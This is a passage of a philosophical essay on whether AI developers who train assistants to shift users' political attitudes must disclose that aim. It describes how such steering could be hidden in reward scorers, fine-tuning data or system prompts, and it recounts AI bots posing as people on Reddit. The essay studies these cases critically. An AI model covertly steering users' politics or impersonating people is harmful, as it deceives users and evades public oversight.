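# Disclosure of AI Developers' Civic Objectives as a Condition of Legitimacy

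## What a civic objective is and what disclosing it could mean

AI developers, the companies that train the models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, strongly influence how those assistants talk about politics. A developer has a civic objective when it deliberately builds into an assistant the aim of changing users' political or social attitudes or conduct. To pursue this aim, the developer has to steer users, which means shaping the assistant's answers to move them towards an aim they did not set. One defence of steering is that a developer may do it if it publishes the rules it trains the assistant to follow, states the aim, and lets users see the steering as it happens.

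Suppose a company worries that supporters of rival parties have come to loathe one another, and it trains its assistant to make them less hostile. It asks samples of users to rate the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), once before they start using the assistant and again some months later, and counts the training as a success if the average rises. No user asked for this; people come for help with a tax form, or to find out what is in an immigration bill. When the assistant answers a question about the bill, it has a lot of room to choose which facts to mention and how to describe the people on the other side.

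Few people would defend an assistant that secretly recruited for one party. Making Democrats and Republicans dislike each other less is a much more attractive aim, which makes it a good test case. If pursuing it secretly is still objectionable, the objection cannot rest entirely on the aim being bad.

### Where the aim enters

If the company's managers have settled on the aim, they can act on it at several points, and an outsider would be much more likely to notice at some than at others.

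The company might start by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small chosen set of example answers. Fine-tuning is inexpensive, and the examples need not mention hostility. The company could write a few hundred answers about tax policy that always present the other party's voters as decent people with understandable reasons. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) moved models to chosen places on the political spectrum with modest amounts of politically aligned text. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, got a similar result from material that looks harmless. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning or left-leaning answers in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible and mild enough to pass content moderation, so someone reading them one at a time would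 have found little to object to. The models still shifted in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, none of which appeared in the data.

Rewards offer a more direct route. A scorer rates the model's answers, and training adjusts the model towards answers that score higher. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built a scorer for persuasion by fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's belief. At every turn a model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. The researchers used their scorer only to pick among finished drafts, but a developer could use the same scorer as a reward in training. The invented company would need to make only a small change, training the scorer to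 predict the 0–100 rating of the other party instead of agreement with a policy. Nobody would have to write the aim down anywhere the model could read it. The model would learn whatever way of talking raises the score, and the company itself might struggle to describe it.

The aim could also go into the model specification, a published document in which a developer sets out how it wants its models to behave. One line would be enough, such as an instruction to help users see the other side's supporters fairly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company trains its models towards its specification and evaluates them against it. OpenAI wants the document to list all the high-level policies that matter for evaluation. It also calls the document "an interface, not an implementation", and leaves out training recipes and some internal policy distinctions. A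 company could therefore reward its model for making users feel warmer towards the other side's supporters, yet publish a specification that contains no false statements and doesn't mention the aim.

A company can change a model's behavior more quickly through its system prompt than by retraining it. The system prompt consists of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and users usually do not see it. The company can change it in an afternoon, and the effects can be drastic. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) recalls that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. Deployers, the businesses and public bodies that build products on a developer's model,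 also write system prompts, so an aim that appears in a product may not be the developer's.

Finally, the company could pursue the objective through rules in the product around the model. It could suggest a follow-up question under every political answer, asking how a supporter of the other party would reply. Or it could test several versions of the assistant and release only the one whose users warm most toward the other party. This release rule would work much like a reward, but it would not appear in the training data, the specification or the prompt.

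Disclosing the objective could mean several things. Publishing the specification reveals the aim only if someone wrote it there, and publishing the system prompt reveals nothing about rewards. A plain public statement ("we train this assistant to make you less hostile to the other party, and we measure whether it does") discloses the aim however the developer trained or instructed the assistant to pursue it, though readers have to trust that the statement is true. A notice during the conversation would also reach users who never open a policy document, presumably most of them. This notice has to be an intent disclosure, which tells users what the assistant is trying to make them think or do, because a label that says only "you are talking to an AI" doesn't reveal the aim.

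### Aims, leans and balance

An AI assistant can shift people's opinions without anyone intending it. Shu and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two historical episodes, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Participants read either Wikipedia's account or one of three factually accurate GPT-4o versions: a default summary, one deliberately framed to be liberal, or one deliberately framed to be conservative. They then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia, 3.57 for the default summary, 3.67 for the liberal version and 3.36 for the conservative one. Compared with Wikipedia, the default summary thus had about half the effect of the liberal version, although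 GPT-4o had not been told to slant it. This effect was small, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately.

A lean of this sort is a civic objective only if the developer intends it, and users cannot see that intent in the model's responses. Most of the larger models lean slightly left on average, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour at odds with its specification. The case is harder when a developer discovers a lean and keeps it. The lean becomes a civic objective, whatever its origin, if the developer kept it because it liked the effect on users. If the developer kept it because removing it would have damaged something else, the lean is a known side effect, which the developer must still answer for.

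A rule about balanced answers is also not a civic objective. Suppose the company had told its assistant only to present each party's case in terms that the party's own supporters would accept. A reviewer could check this by reading transcripts, and the assistant would have followed the rule even if users remained as hostile as ever. The invented company would count that outcome as a failure, because its target is users' attitudes. Balanced answers might well reduce hostility as a by-product, but the two aims conflict when a true and relevant fact makes the other party look bad. A balance rule requires the assistant to report the fact, while the warmth target gives the company a reason to have it softened or left out.

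Balance is also a difficult objective, because anyone who promises it has to say what it is measured from. When Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on economics answers they had written to be balanced, the resulting model was to the right of the original.

### How far a conversation moves people

Civic objectives raise questions about legitimacy mainly because they could work. Experiments leave little doubt that short conversations with an AI can change political attitudes, though the size and duration of the change vary widely.

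The largest set comes from the 2025 work of Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 76,977 UK adults each talked by text with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, averaging nine minutes, in which the model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, the average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

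Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The most effective of eight prompting strategies told the model to supply facts and evidence, and persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims. But only 62% of the claims one version of GPT-4o made under that prompt were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. This matters for civic objectives because an assistant that persuades by giving many facts is hard to tell apart from one that is answering the question.

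In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI models could persuade voters about candidates as well as policies. They recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election and randomly matched each with a model that advocated for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model had instructions to be respectful and fact-based, and participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the model's candidate rose by around 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale after three rounds of messages, and that about a third of the increase remained a month later.

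The shifts varied widely around the average. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 1.51. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), the shift among opponents was about 10 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest change was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, and that people who knew less about politics moved more. Views of presidential candidates whom voters have watched for years are probably among the hardest to change.

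More recent work compares AI with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations without telling participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. Elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues and were paid to research them, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as they did. Five to ten months later, a longer gap than in earlier studies, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

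All of these models were instructed to win an argument. Two other experiments come closer to the invented company's aim, because they measured warmth towards the other party on the same 0–100 scale. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), 500 American partisans talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical member of the opposing party, with the task of learning how the other side thinks about environmental policy. Their warmth towards the other side rose by 4.3 points, which the researchers equate with undoing eight years of growing animosity. Participants whose beliefs about the other side became more accurate also tended to warm to it more. In a later experiment with Democrats only, most of the gain had faded within a week.

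Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, varied a chatbot's party and its opinion separately in a study of 1,983 US adults. A chatbot from the other party that agreed with the participant raised warmth towards that party by 4.3 points, compared with an agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party. Participants' policy views did not change, and the gain in warmth had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later. A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed also narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties, but mostly by making people cooler towards their own side. This is a worry for anyone drafting a disclosure, because a company that announced it was "reducing polarisation" could be making people warmer towards the other party or cooler towards their own.

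It is unclear how well this carries over to an everyday assistant, because the chatbots in both experiments spoke as party supporters, and paid participants had conversations that people might not choose to have. On the other hand, an effect that fades in a week matters more if the user comes back every day. Hackenburg and colleagues say in the 2026 paper that it is still an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the change. They also point out that if every campaign has equally good AI, the gains go to the suppliers, who decide which positions their models will and will not argue for.

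A developer with a civic objective may also have a reason to keep quiet about it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that models are less persuasive when people perceive them as politically biased, and a declared political aim could easily look like bias.

### Two senses of legitimacy, three claims

Vargiu and Nai ask who controls this capacity. They expect that transparency about what companies train their models for will become part of campaign regulation. Whether transparency would make that control legitimate depends first on what "legitimate" means.

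Normative legitimacy concerns whether those who exercise a power are morally entitled to it. Perceived legitimacy concerns whether the people affected regard the power as rightful, which surveys and experiments can measure. Suppose the invented company told its users about the aim and 80% approved. Their approval would settle much about perceived legitimacy, but not whether the 80% can accept the steering on behalf of the other 20%, who use the same assistant. If the company had told nobody, high satisfaction with the assistant would not count as approval of the aim for either kind of legitimacy, since users cannot approve of something they have never heard of.

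Three claims about disclosure then need testing, each of them in both senses.

One claim is that disclosure is necessary, meaning that no civic objective is legitimate unless the developer discloses it. A single case of legitimate but undisclosed steering would refute this claim. The invented company has a benign aim, so it is a reasonable case to test.

Another claim is that disclosure is sufficient, so that if the company tells users what it is doing and they keep using the assistant, nobody has grounds for complaint. A counterexample would be an objective that stays illegitimate however openly the company declares it. The two claims are independent. Disclosure could be necessary for legitimacy and still be far from sufficient.

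The weakest of the three claims is that disclosure helps make a company legitimate without being necessary or sufficient for legitimacy. Disclosure might make the company's steering easier to resist, or give critics a stated objective to hold the company to, and so strengthen a case for legitimacy that rests mainly on other grounds. This claim is the easiest to believe and the hardest to refute, because "helps" is vague until someone specifies how much disclosure helps and with what.

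## Is hidden influence wrong because it is hidden?

If a company secretly trains its assistant to make users like the opposing political party more, the obvious complaint is the secrecy. Telling users would be enough if secrecy were the only wrong, but it would not remedy any other. Philosophers have mostly treated this as a question about manipulation, asking whether influence must be hidden to count as manipulation and whether the hiding is what makes it wrong.

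### Four things a developer can hide

A developer can hide who is influencing the user, to what end, by what method, and with what effect. Disclosing one of these leaves the others hidden. Users of the invented company's assistant already know that they are talking to an AI and which company made it. If the company announces its aim, they still can't tell whether the assistant pursues it by explaining the other side's reasons, which many people would accept, or by leaving out the other side's worst moments, which those same people would resent. If the company also describes its method, a user who has warmed to the other party over six months still doesn't know how much of the change came from the assistant.

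The company can't tell that user either. It can estimate an average effect by comparing people who use the trained assistant with people who use an untrained one, but nobody can observe how a particular person would have felt without it. A company can also reveal the effect while hiding the aim. For example, it could publish a study showing that its users grow less hostile without mentioning that it trained the assistant to have that effect.

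A University of Zurich team hid its identity while posting AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The project ran from November 2024 to March 2025 (Willison, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). The forum had 3.8 million members (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*), and the bots made more than a thousand comments (404 Media, *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*). *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, from heise online, puts the number of accounts at 13, while other reports say dozens.

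The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. They also tailored arguments to people's posting histories, as BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors* describes. Posters on this forum can mark a reply that has changed their mind. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that AI comments earned these marks three to six times as often as human ones. The posters knew that commenters were trying to change their minds, and those who marked a reply knew that it had worked, but they did not know that the commenter was a machine with an invented life story.

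The researchers told the moderators about the study only after it had ended. They said in a note, which appears in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that a human had checked every comment for harm. Under Kant's principle of publicity, an aim that can succeed only in secret is suspect for that reason. The moderators objected that bots had claimed to be people they were not. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), they also pointed out that OpenAI had used data from the same forum without experimenting on anyone who had not consented.

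Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell lab that studies online communities, worried that people would stop trusting the forum, which would harm even members who had never read a bot's comment. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but considered the risks minimal and saw no reason to suppress the results. Reddit's chief lawyer then said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university announced an investigation and said the researchers had themselves decided not to publish.

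Google hid much less in February 2024, and the public noticed much faster. Image generators tended to draw doctors as white men, and Google wanted its Gemini chatbot to show a wider range of people. When someone asked for a picture, the system could add words about ethnicity or gender to the request before passing it to the image model. Users could not see this, as with the later change to Grok's instructions. Requests for German soldiers in 1943 produced pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniform, and Gemini depicted some of America's founders as Black. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

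Google probably had no civic objective here, since its stated reason was that the feature should work well for users around the world. The case is still useful because only the method was really hidden. Users knew whose product it was and could guess the aim, and anyone who had seen photographs of the German army could recognise the method's effects in the picture. When an answer about an immigration bill leaves out an ugly quotation, readers can't detect the omission from the answer alone.

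### The case for calling hidden influence manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that manipulation is hidden influence. They start with persuasion and coercion. A manager who wants her sales team to work late can persuade them by arguing that long summer evenings bring more customers, or by offering overtime pay. Both count as persuasion because the team can see what she is doing and can refuse. If she threatens to sack them, she is coercing them, because she has removed every acceptable alternative. Even then, they understand what is happening and decide for themselves to give in.

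The next step in the argument is that people who realise someone is trying to influence them can take that into account, and either discount what they hear or resist it. (Whether people who know an AI's aim do resist it better has to be tested by experiment.) So an influence can take the decision away from them only if they don't notice it. Susser and colleagues conclude that manipulation is influence that someone deliberately hides from the person influenced. Manipulation is more effective and more worrying when it exploits a weakness or targets an individual, but it doesn't have to do either.

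Under this definition, people can manipulate someone with true information and for her own good. Suppose someone who loves martinis agrees that she shouldn't spend the evening drinking them. Her friends post accurate articles about alcohol and weight gain where they know she will see them, and she stays sober. Susser and colleagues think the friends manipulated her because they influenced her decision without her knowledge, whereas friends who openly paraded martinis in front of her would only have tempted her.

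The last premise explains what is wrong with hidden influence. Susser and colleagues define autonomy as the capacity to make one's own choices, for reasons that one could identify and endorse if asked. People under hidden influence do not know part of why they acted as they did. This harms them even if they would have made the same choice anyway, though a great enough benefit can outweigh the harm, as when someone manipulates a kidnapper to save the victim.

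Nobody knows everything that shapes a decision, so the view needs some limit on how much people have to know. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues answer that a rough idea of why the warnings are there and how they work is enough. If it came out that the alcohol lobby had paid for the warnings to drive smokers to drink, people would rightly feel manipulated, although the packets would look the same. They make a similar point about Minnesota, which encouraged tax compliance by telling residents, truthfully, that 90% of them paid. This was plausibly manipulation if the state hid its purpose.

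The premise about autonomy is probably the most vulnerable. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), reports an objection from the philosopher Sarah Buss. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation, since courtship is full of it. Noggle suggests in reply that someone with false information is less able to pursue the ends she has chosen, and so is less autonomous. That reply works well for lies but less well for the friends' accurate articles, which left the drinker with no false belief except perhaps about why the articles had appeared.

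AI researchers often start from the same definition of AI manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

### Manipulation in plain sight

Guilt trips are a reason to doubt the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terrible and cancels. Mike need not hide anything for this to work, and most people would still call it manipulative.

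Susser and colleagues accept this implication. They argue that Mike coerced Janice if she could not resist, and that otherwise she acted on bad reasons and the decision was hers. Another of Klenk's cases makes this view harder to accept. Zaire works in online marketing and knows how targeted advertising operates. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products online, and although she had no plans for children, she begins to doubt herself. Nobody coerced Zaire, but saying that she merely acted on bad reasons leaves out the advertisers, who kept pressing a sensitive subject because doing so might be profitable.

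Klenk also has an objection that doesn't depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation must be hidden, the same sales trick is manipulation when a tired customer misses it but not when an alert one notices it. The classification then depends on how the customer reacts, when it should depend on what the salesman did. Klenk fears that governments would find it convenient to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. This objection seems weaker than the guilt-trip example, because Susser and colleagues also define manipulative *practices*, which they judge by the influencer's strategy whether or not it succeeds.

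Klenk's own proposal is that the fault lies in the influencer's attitude to reasons. Someone acts manipulatively if he wants another person to do, think or feel something and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person whatever reasons there are to do so. The test is whether he would have chosen the method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk first called this carelessness but now calls it the indifference view because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, the earlier word suggested laziness, and many manipulators are meticulous schemers.

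In 1996 Noggle defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. This definition covers trickery well but has trouble with nagging and peer pressure, which needn't give anyone a false belief. His 2025 book therefore widens the definition to inducing a mistake, which includes giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. Neither definition requires the influence to be hidden, although mistakes are easier to induce in people who aren't expecting them.

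*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes four criteria for manipulation that suit a machine: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change something about a person if doing so would raise its reward in training. It has intent, whether or not it is conscious, if its behaviour looks like planning towards that change and is not a fluke. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm is the hardest to define because it has to be measured against a baseline, and people's politics would have changed in some direction anyway.

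The invented company meets the incentive criterion by design if it rewards answers for raising users' ratings of the other party. Whether the company does harm depends on a political judgement. Some people think warmth towards the other party is good for everyone, and others think that party has earned their hostility. Carroll and colleagues don't offer a formula for combining the criteria, but they think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. Influence that people know about is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it, and Carroll and colleagues call it coercion if they don't.

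### Tact, true reasons and convenient gaps

A teacher has two pupils who can't stand each other. She puts them on the same project and praises each one's good work where the other will hear it, without telling them what she is doing. She has hidden both her aim and her method, much as the drinker's friends did, but hardly anyone would object.

Susser and colleagues could answer that the teacher hides nothing in the sense that matters, because pupils and parents broadly expect teachers to do this sort of thing, just as smokers understand the warnings on the packet. Noggle could answer more simply that praise for good work induces no mistake. The teacher passes Klenk's test if she chose praise because it lets each pupil see something worth respecting in the other. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, instead counts many of the small,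 non-rational influences that smooth over social awkwardness as manipulation, but argues that manipulation is not typically bad.

The teacher's excuse does not easily apply to an AI company. Patricia Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. Part of a teacher's job is to guide how pupils treat one another, and parents can complain to the school if she does it badly. Someone who asks an assistant what is in an immigration bill has not asked it to improve her feelings about other people. A developer could try to change those terms by announcing a civic objective, which may be one of the more useful things disclosure can do, but users would still have to accept the new terms.

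Suppose this user now asks how the debate on the bill went. The assistant might add a true and relevant reason why supporters of the other party voted as they did. Or it might omit an equally true and relevant fact, that a leading member of that party called his opponents traitors. If the company has hidden its aim, Susser and colleagues have to call both answers manipulation, on the same grounds as the friends' articles.

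Most people would probably think the omission worse, and Noggle's account explains why. The omission gives the user too rosy a picture of the debate, while the added reason need not leave her with any mistake. But true additions can also mislead. Carroll and colleagues mention someone who tells a friend about real, recent plane crashes to keep him from boarding a plane. For Noggle too, a true reason given far too much weight would count as manipulation.

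Noggle's 1996 definition measures the target's beliefs and feelings by the influencer's own standards, so engineers who sincerely regard the insult as a distraction from the bill would not be manipulating anyone when they train the assistant to drop it. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, apply an objective standard, under which sincere engineers could still be manipulating people. The objective standard seems better for judging a developer, since people who build political aims into products will usually believe in them.

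For Klenk, how the company came to choose the answer matters more than what the answer contains. If the company's scorer rewards whatever makes users warmer, the assistant gives a true reason only when that scores better than conveniently leaving it out. The company is then indifferent to reasons, even when the user gets a perfectly good answer. The same answer would not be manipulative if the company had told the assistant to explain each side's reasons, and would have dropped that instruction if it stopped producing such explanations.

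### How much of the wrong disclosure removes

If manipulation is hidden influence, the company can remove nearly all of this wrong by telling users its aim and roughly how the assistant pursues it. It has to tell them while they can still take the information into account, and the aim it states has to be its real one. A company that said it wanted civic peace, when it mainly wanted to look harmless to regulators, would be like the alcohol lobby behind the cigarette warnings.

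Carroll and colleagues ask that people agree to influence as well as know about it. A user might read the developer's notice, dislike the aim it discloses, and carry on because her employer has paid for this assistant and no other. "Coercion" seems too strong a word for this, since she can ignore what the assistant tells her about politics. But reading the notice and continuing to use the assistant does not mean she has agreed to be influenced.

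On Noggle's account, disclosure removes the wrong only as far as it prevents or corrects the mistake. It can do this fairly well when an answer overemphasizes one true reason, because a user who knows the aim can give that reason less weight. It does much less when an answer omits something, because the user learns from the notice that something may be missing but not what it is. She may imagine something worse than the real insult, or nothing at all. The assistant could correct her mistake only by reporting the insult, and the company would then no longer be using omission to influence her.

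Disclosure does not remove manipulation as Klenk defines it. The company could publish its reward, its prompts and its results and still select answers without caring whether they reveal reasons. To stop manipulating people, it would have to change how it selects those answers. But Klenk does not think that manipulation is always wrong. Parents manipulate small children in his sense, often permissibly. Disclosure might help to make a company's manipulation permissible too, though his definition doesn't settle whether it would.

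The guilt trip and the baby advertisements are good evidence that influence can be wrong for reasons other than being hidden. Suppose an assistant announced that it wanted to reduce hostility, and then told users, whenever they criticised the other party, that people like them were tearing the country apart. This would be objectionable even though the assistant had been entirely open. In the case of the friends and their articles, everything they posted was true and it did the drinker good, so her only possible complaint is that they went behind her back. Hiding therefore looks like a separate wrong, though sometimes a small one. Disclosure would remove the whole wrong only where the assistant's answers are already accurate, complete and free of pressure, and users can accept or reject them.

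In the Gemini case, listing the added words under each picture would have let users object to the rewriting or ask for the picture again without it, but the pictures of soldiers from 1943 would still have been inaccurate. The Zurich team could have labelled its comments as AI-written, which would have made it hard for a bot to pose as a rape survivor. But Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is only ever wrong because it infringes some other right, and labelling would not have removed at least one possible infringement. The researchers were experimenting on people who had not agreed to take part, in a forum whose rules banned AI-generated comments. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand, so they want researchers to ask permission as well as disclose what they are doing.

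## Could the aim survive being stated publicly?

The Zurich researchers said that disclosing their bots would have made the study unfeasible. In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed a publicity test, under which a policy that can succeed only in secret is unjust. By this test, a company would have to give up any civic objective that it could not announce without ruining it. But a company can pass the test without telling anyone anything, so the case for actual disclosure needs a further argument.

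### Kant's test and its descendants

Kant set out this test for maxims, the policies on which people act, in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace*. In the translation used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), actions that bear on other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". One of Kant's examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small neighbour whose land splits the large state's territory in two. If the large state announced its plan, other small states would unite against it and rival powers would compete for the neighbour's land. Kant took such opposition as evidence of injustice because he thought everyone would oppose a policy only if it threatened everyone.

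Kant's publicity test can show that a policy is wrong but, as Kant himself said, not that it is right, so it could never make disclosure sufficient for legitimacy. The test is also hypothetical, because whoever applies it imagines telling an ideal, rational public about the policy and does not have to tell a real one.

Kant also sketched a less-discussed companion principle, under which policies that *need* publicity to succeed are in harmony with both politics and right. An assistant that offered to explain how the other party's supporters see an issue would be a modest example, since users have to know about the offer to accept it.

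John Rawls asked for more than Kant did. He wanted the principles of justice that govern a society's main institutions to work as a public standard, so they must not depend on anyone's ignorance of them. People must also be able to tell what the principles require and check, at least roughly, whether others comply, just as anyone can see how much litter there is without knowing who dropped it. Rawls also wanted everyone to know the principles and to know that everyone else knows them.

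The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that justice often has to rely on good faith. During the Second World War, people in Britain expected one another to "do their bit", although nobody could have said exactly how much that was. A company might claim the same latitude for a vague promise to be good for democracy. But people in wartime Britain at least knew what the effort was for, while the public cannot tell from such a promise what the company is trying to achieve.

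In *The Publicity Principle* (1996), the philosopher David Luban connects Kant's test with the Enlightenment belief that ordinary citizens can judge political affairs for themselves. He contrasts this belief with the older view, held by Plato and Machiavelli, that governments need to lie. He also distinguishes degrees of publicity, from everyone knowing about a policy, to everyone also knowing that the others know, to people openly debating it. The differences matter for AI assistants because people mostly use them alone. A user who reads about the company's aim in a policy document can stop using the assistant, but she is unlikely to start a campaign unless she thinks other people have read about it too.

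The best-known modern version concerns nudges, which Sunstein (2019) describes as interventions that steer people in a particular direction but leave them free to go their own way. A reminder is one example. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein credit Rawls with the principle that a government should not choose a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. They argue that a government that breaks this rule faces embarrassment or worse if the policy comes out, but they give more weight to the respect it owes the people it governs.

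Thaler and Sunstein's version can give different results from Kant's. Kant asks whether a policy would still work once people knew about it, while Thaler and Sunstein ask whether the policymaker could justify it. A company might be able to justify an aim that would fail once announced.

### The argument that disclosure is necessary

All these tests were written with states in mind, and an AI developer makes no laws and imprisons nobody. An argument for disclosure by developers therefore has to start from the kind of influence they have:

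1. A developer that pursues a civic objective uses its influence over people's political attitudes or conduct for an aim that those people did not set.
2. Using influence in this way is legitimate only if the people affected have a real opportunity to object to the aim.
3. People have no real opportunity to object to an aim they do not know about.
4. People will not know about the aim unless the developer discloses it.
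5. Therefore, a civic objective is legitimate only if the developer discloses it.

Premise 1 follows from what a civic objective is, and premise 3 is hard to deny. A user can complain that an answer about the immigration bill seems bland, but she cannot object to an aim she has never heard of.

Premise 4 is a factual claim that will sometimes be false. An employee might leak the aim, or researchers might infer it from thousands of answers. A leak would give people the opportunity to object, though a company that had tried to prevent it could hardly take credit. Strictly speaking, then, the argument shows that people have to learn of the aim while objecting can still make a difference, which only the developer can ensure.

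Most of the disagreement is about premise 2. Someone who likes Kant's imaginary public could replace it with a weaker premise, that steering is legitimate only if people would have no good objection to it, which would make premises 3 and 4 irrelevant. The managers of the invented company could then meet, honestly conclude that they could defend their aim in public, and keep it secret.

The managers would hear only the objections they had thought of. A user whose brother faces deportation under a policy of the other party might say that her hostility is a reasonable response to a threat, and that she does not want a software company to treat it as a problem. The managers may never have considered anyone like her, or they may have decided she was wrong. Either way, if the company has not stated its aim, she cannot argue with them, discount what the assistant tells her, or complain to a journalist.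 Even if the managers are right that she has no good objection, she has had no chance to show that they are mistaken.

Government officials have sometimes been the only judges of their own secret policies. Poland's leaders, for example, helped the United States with its secret programme for transferring and detaining terrorism suspects. According to the Blog of the APA (2026), they considered this a necessary security measure because they saw the American alliance as protection against Russia. They may well have believed they could defend the policy if they had to, but Polish citizens could not hold them to account for it without knowing it existed.

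People who care only about whether an aim *could* survive publicity still have a reason to want it published. Luban argues that the best way to get officials to choose policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that those policies will be made public. Kant's view may also have been more demanding than his formula suggests. Zinkin (2016) argues in *Making the Ideal Real* that Kant's moral philosophy includes a duty not to keep one's maxims secret, and that this openness makes moral progress possible.

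Publishing an aim may also improve a company's conduct. John Stuart Mill thought that merely having to account for their actions pushes people towards actions they can give a decent account of. The political theorist Jon Elster added that a speaker who has publicly taken an impartial position looks opportunistic if he drops it when it stops suiting him. If the invented company had announced that it wanted to reduce hostility towards whichever party a user opposed, making an exception for a party threatening to regulate it would be awkward.

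The evidence for this effect is mixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union tended to appeal to self-interest more in public than in private. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that central bank advisers concerned about their careers were less likely to voice dissent when their discussions were public. Staff might also withhold doubts about a civic objective if they expected outsiders to read the minutes. This is a reason to publish the aim and the case for it, but not every internal argument about it.

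### Sidgwick's case for saying nothing

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, would have rejected premise 2. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall, so they value an opportunity to object only for the good it does.

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick argues that an act can be right partly because few others will imitate it. Universal celibacy would be a catastrophe, for example, but nobody minds if a few people choose it, because there is no danger that everyone will follow them. He then considers acts that more people would imitate, or that would weaken a useful moral rule, if they became widely known. He concludes that it may be right to do something in secret that would be wrong "in the face of the world".

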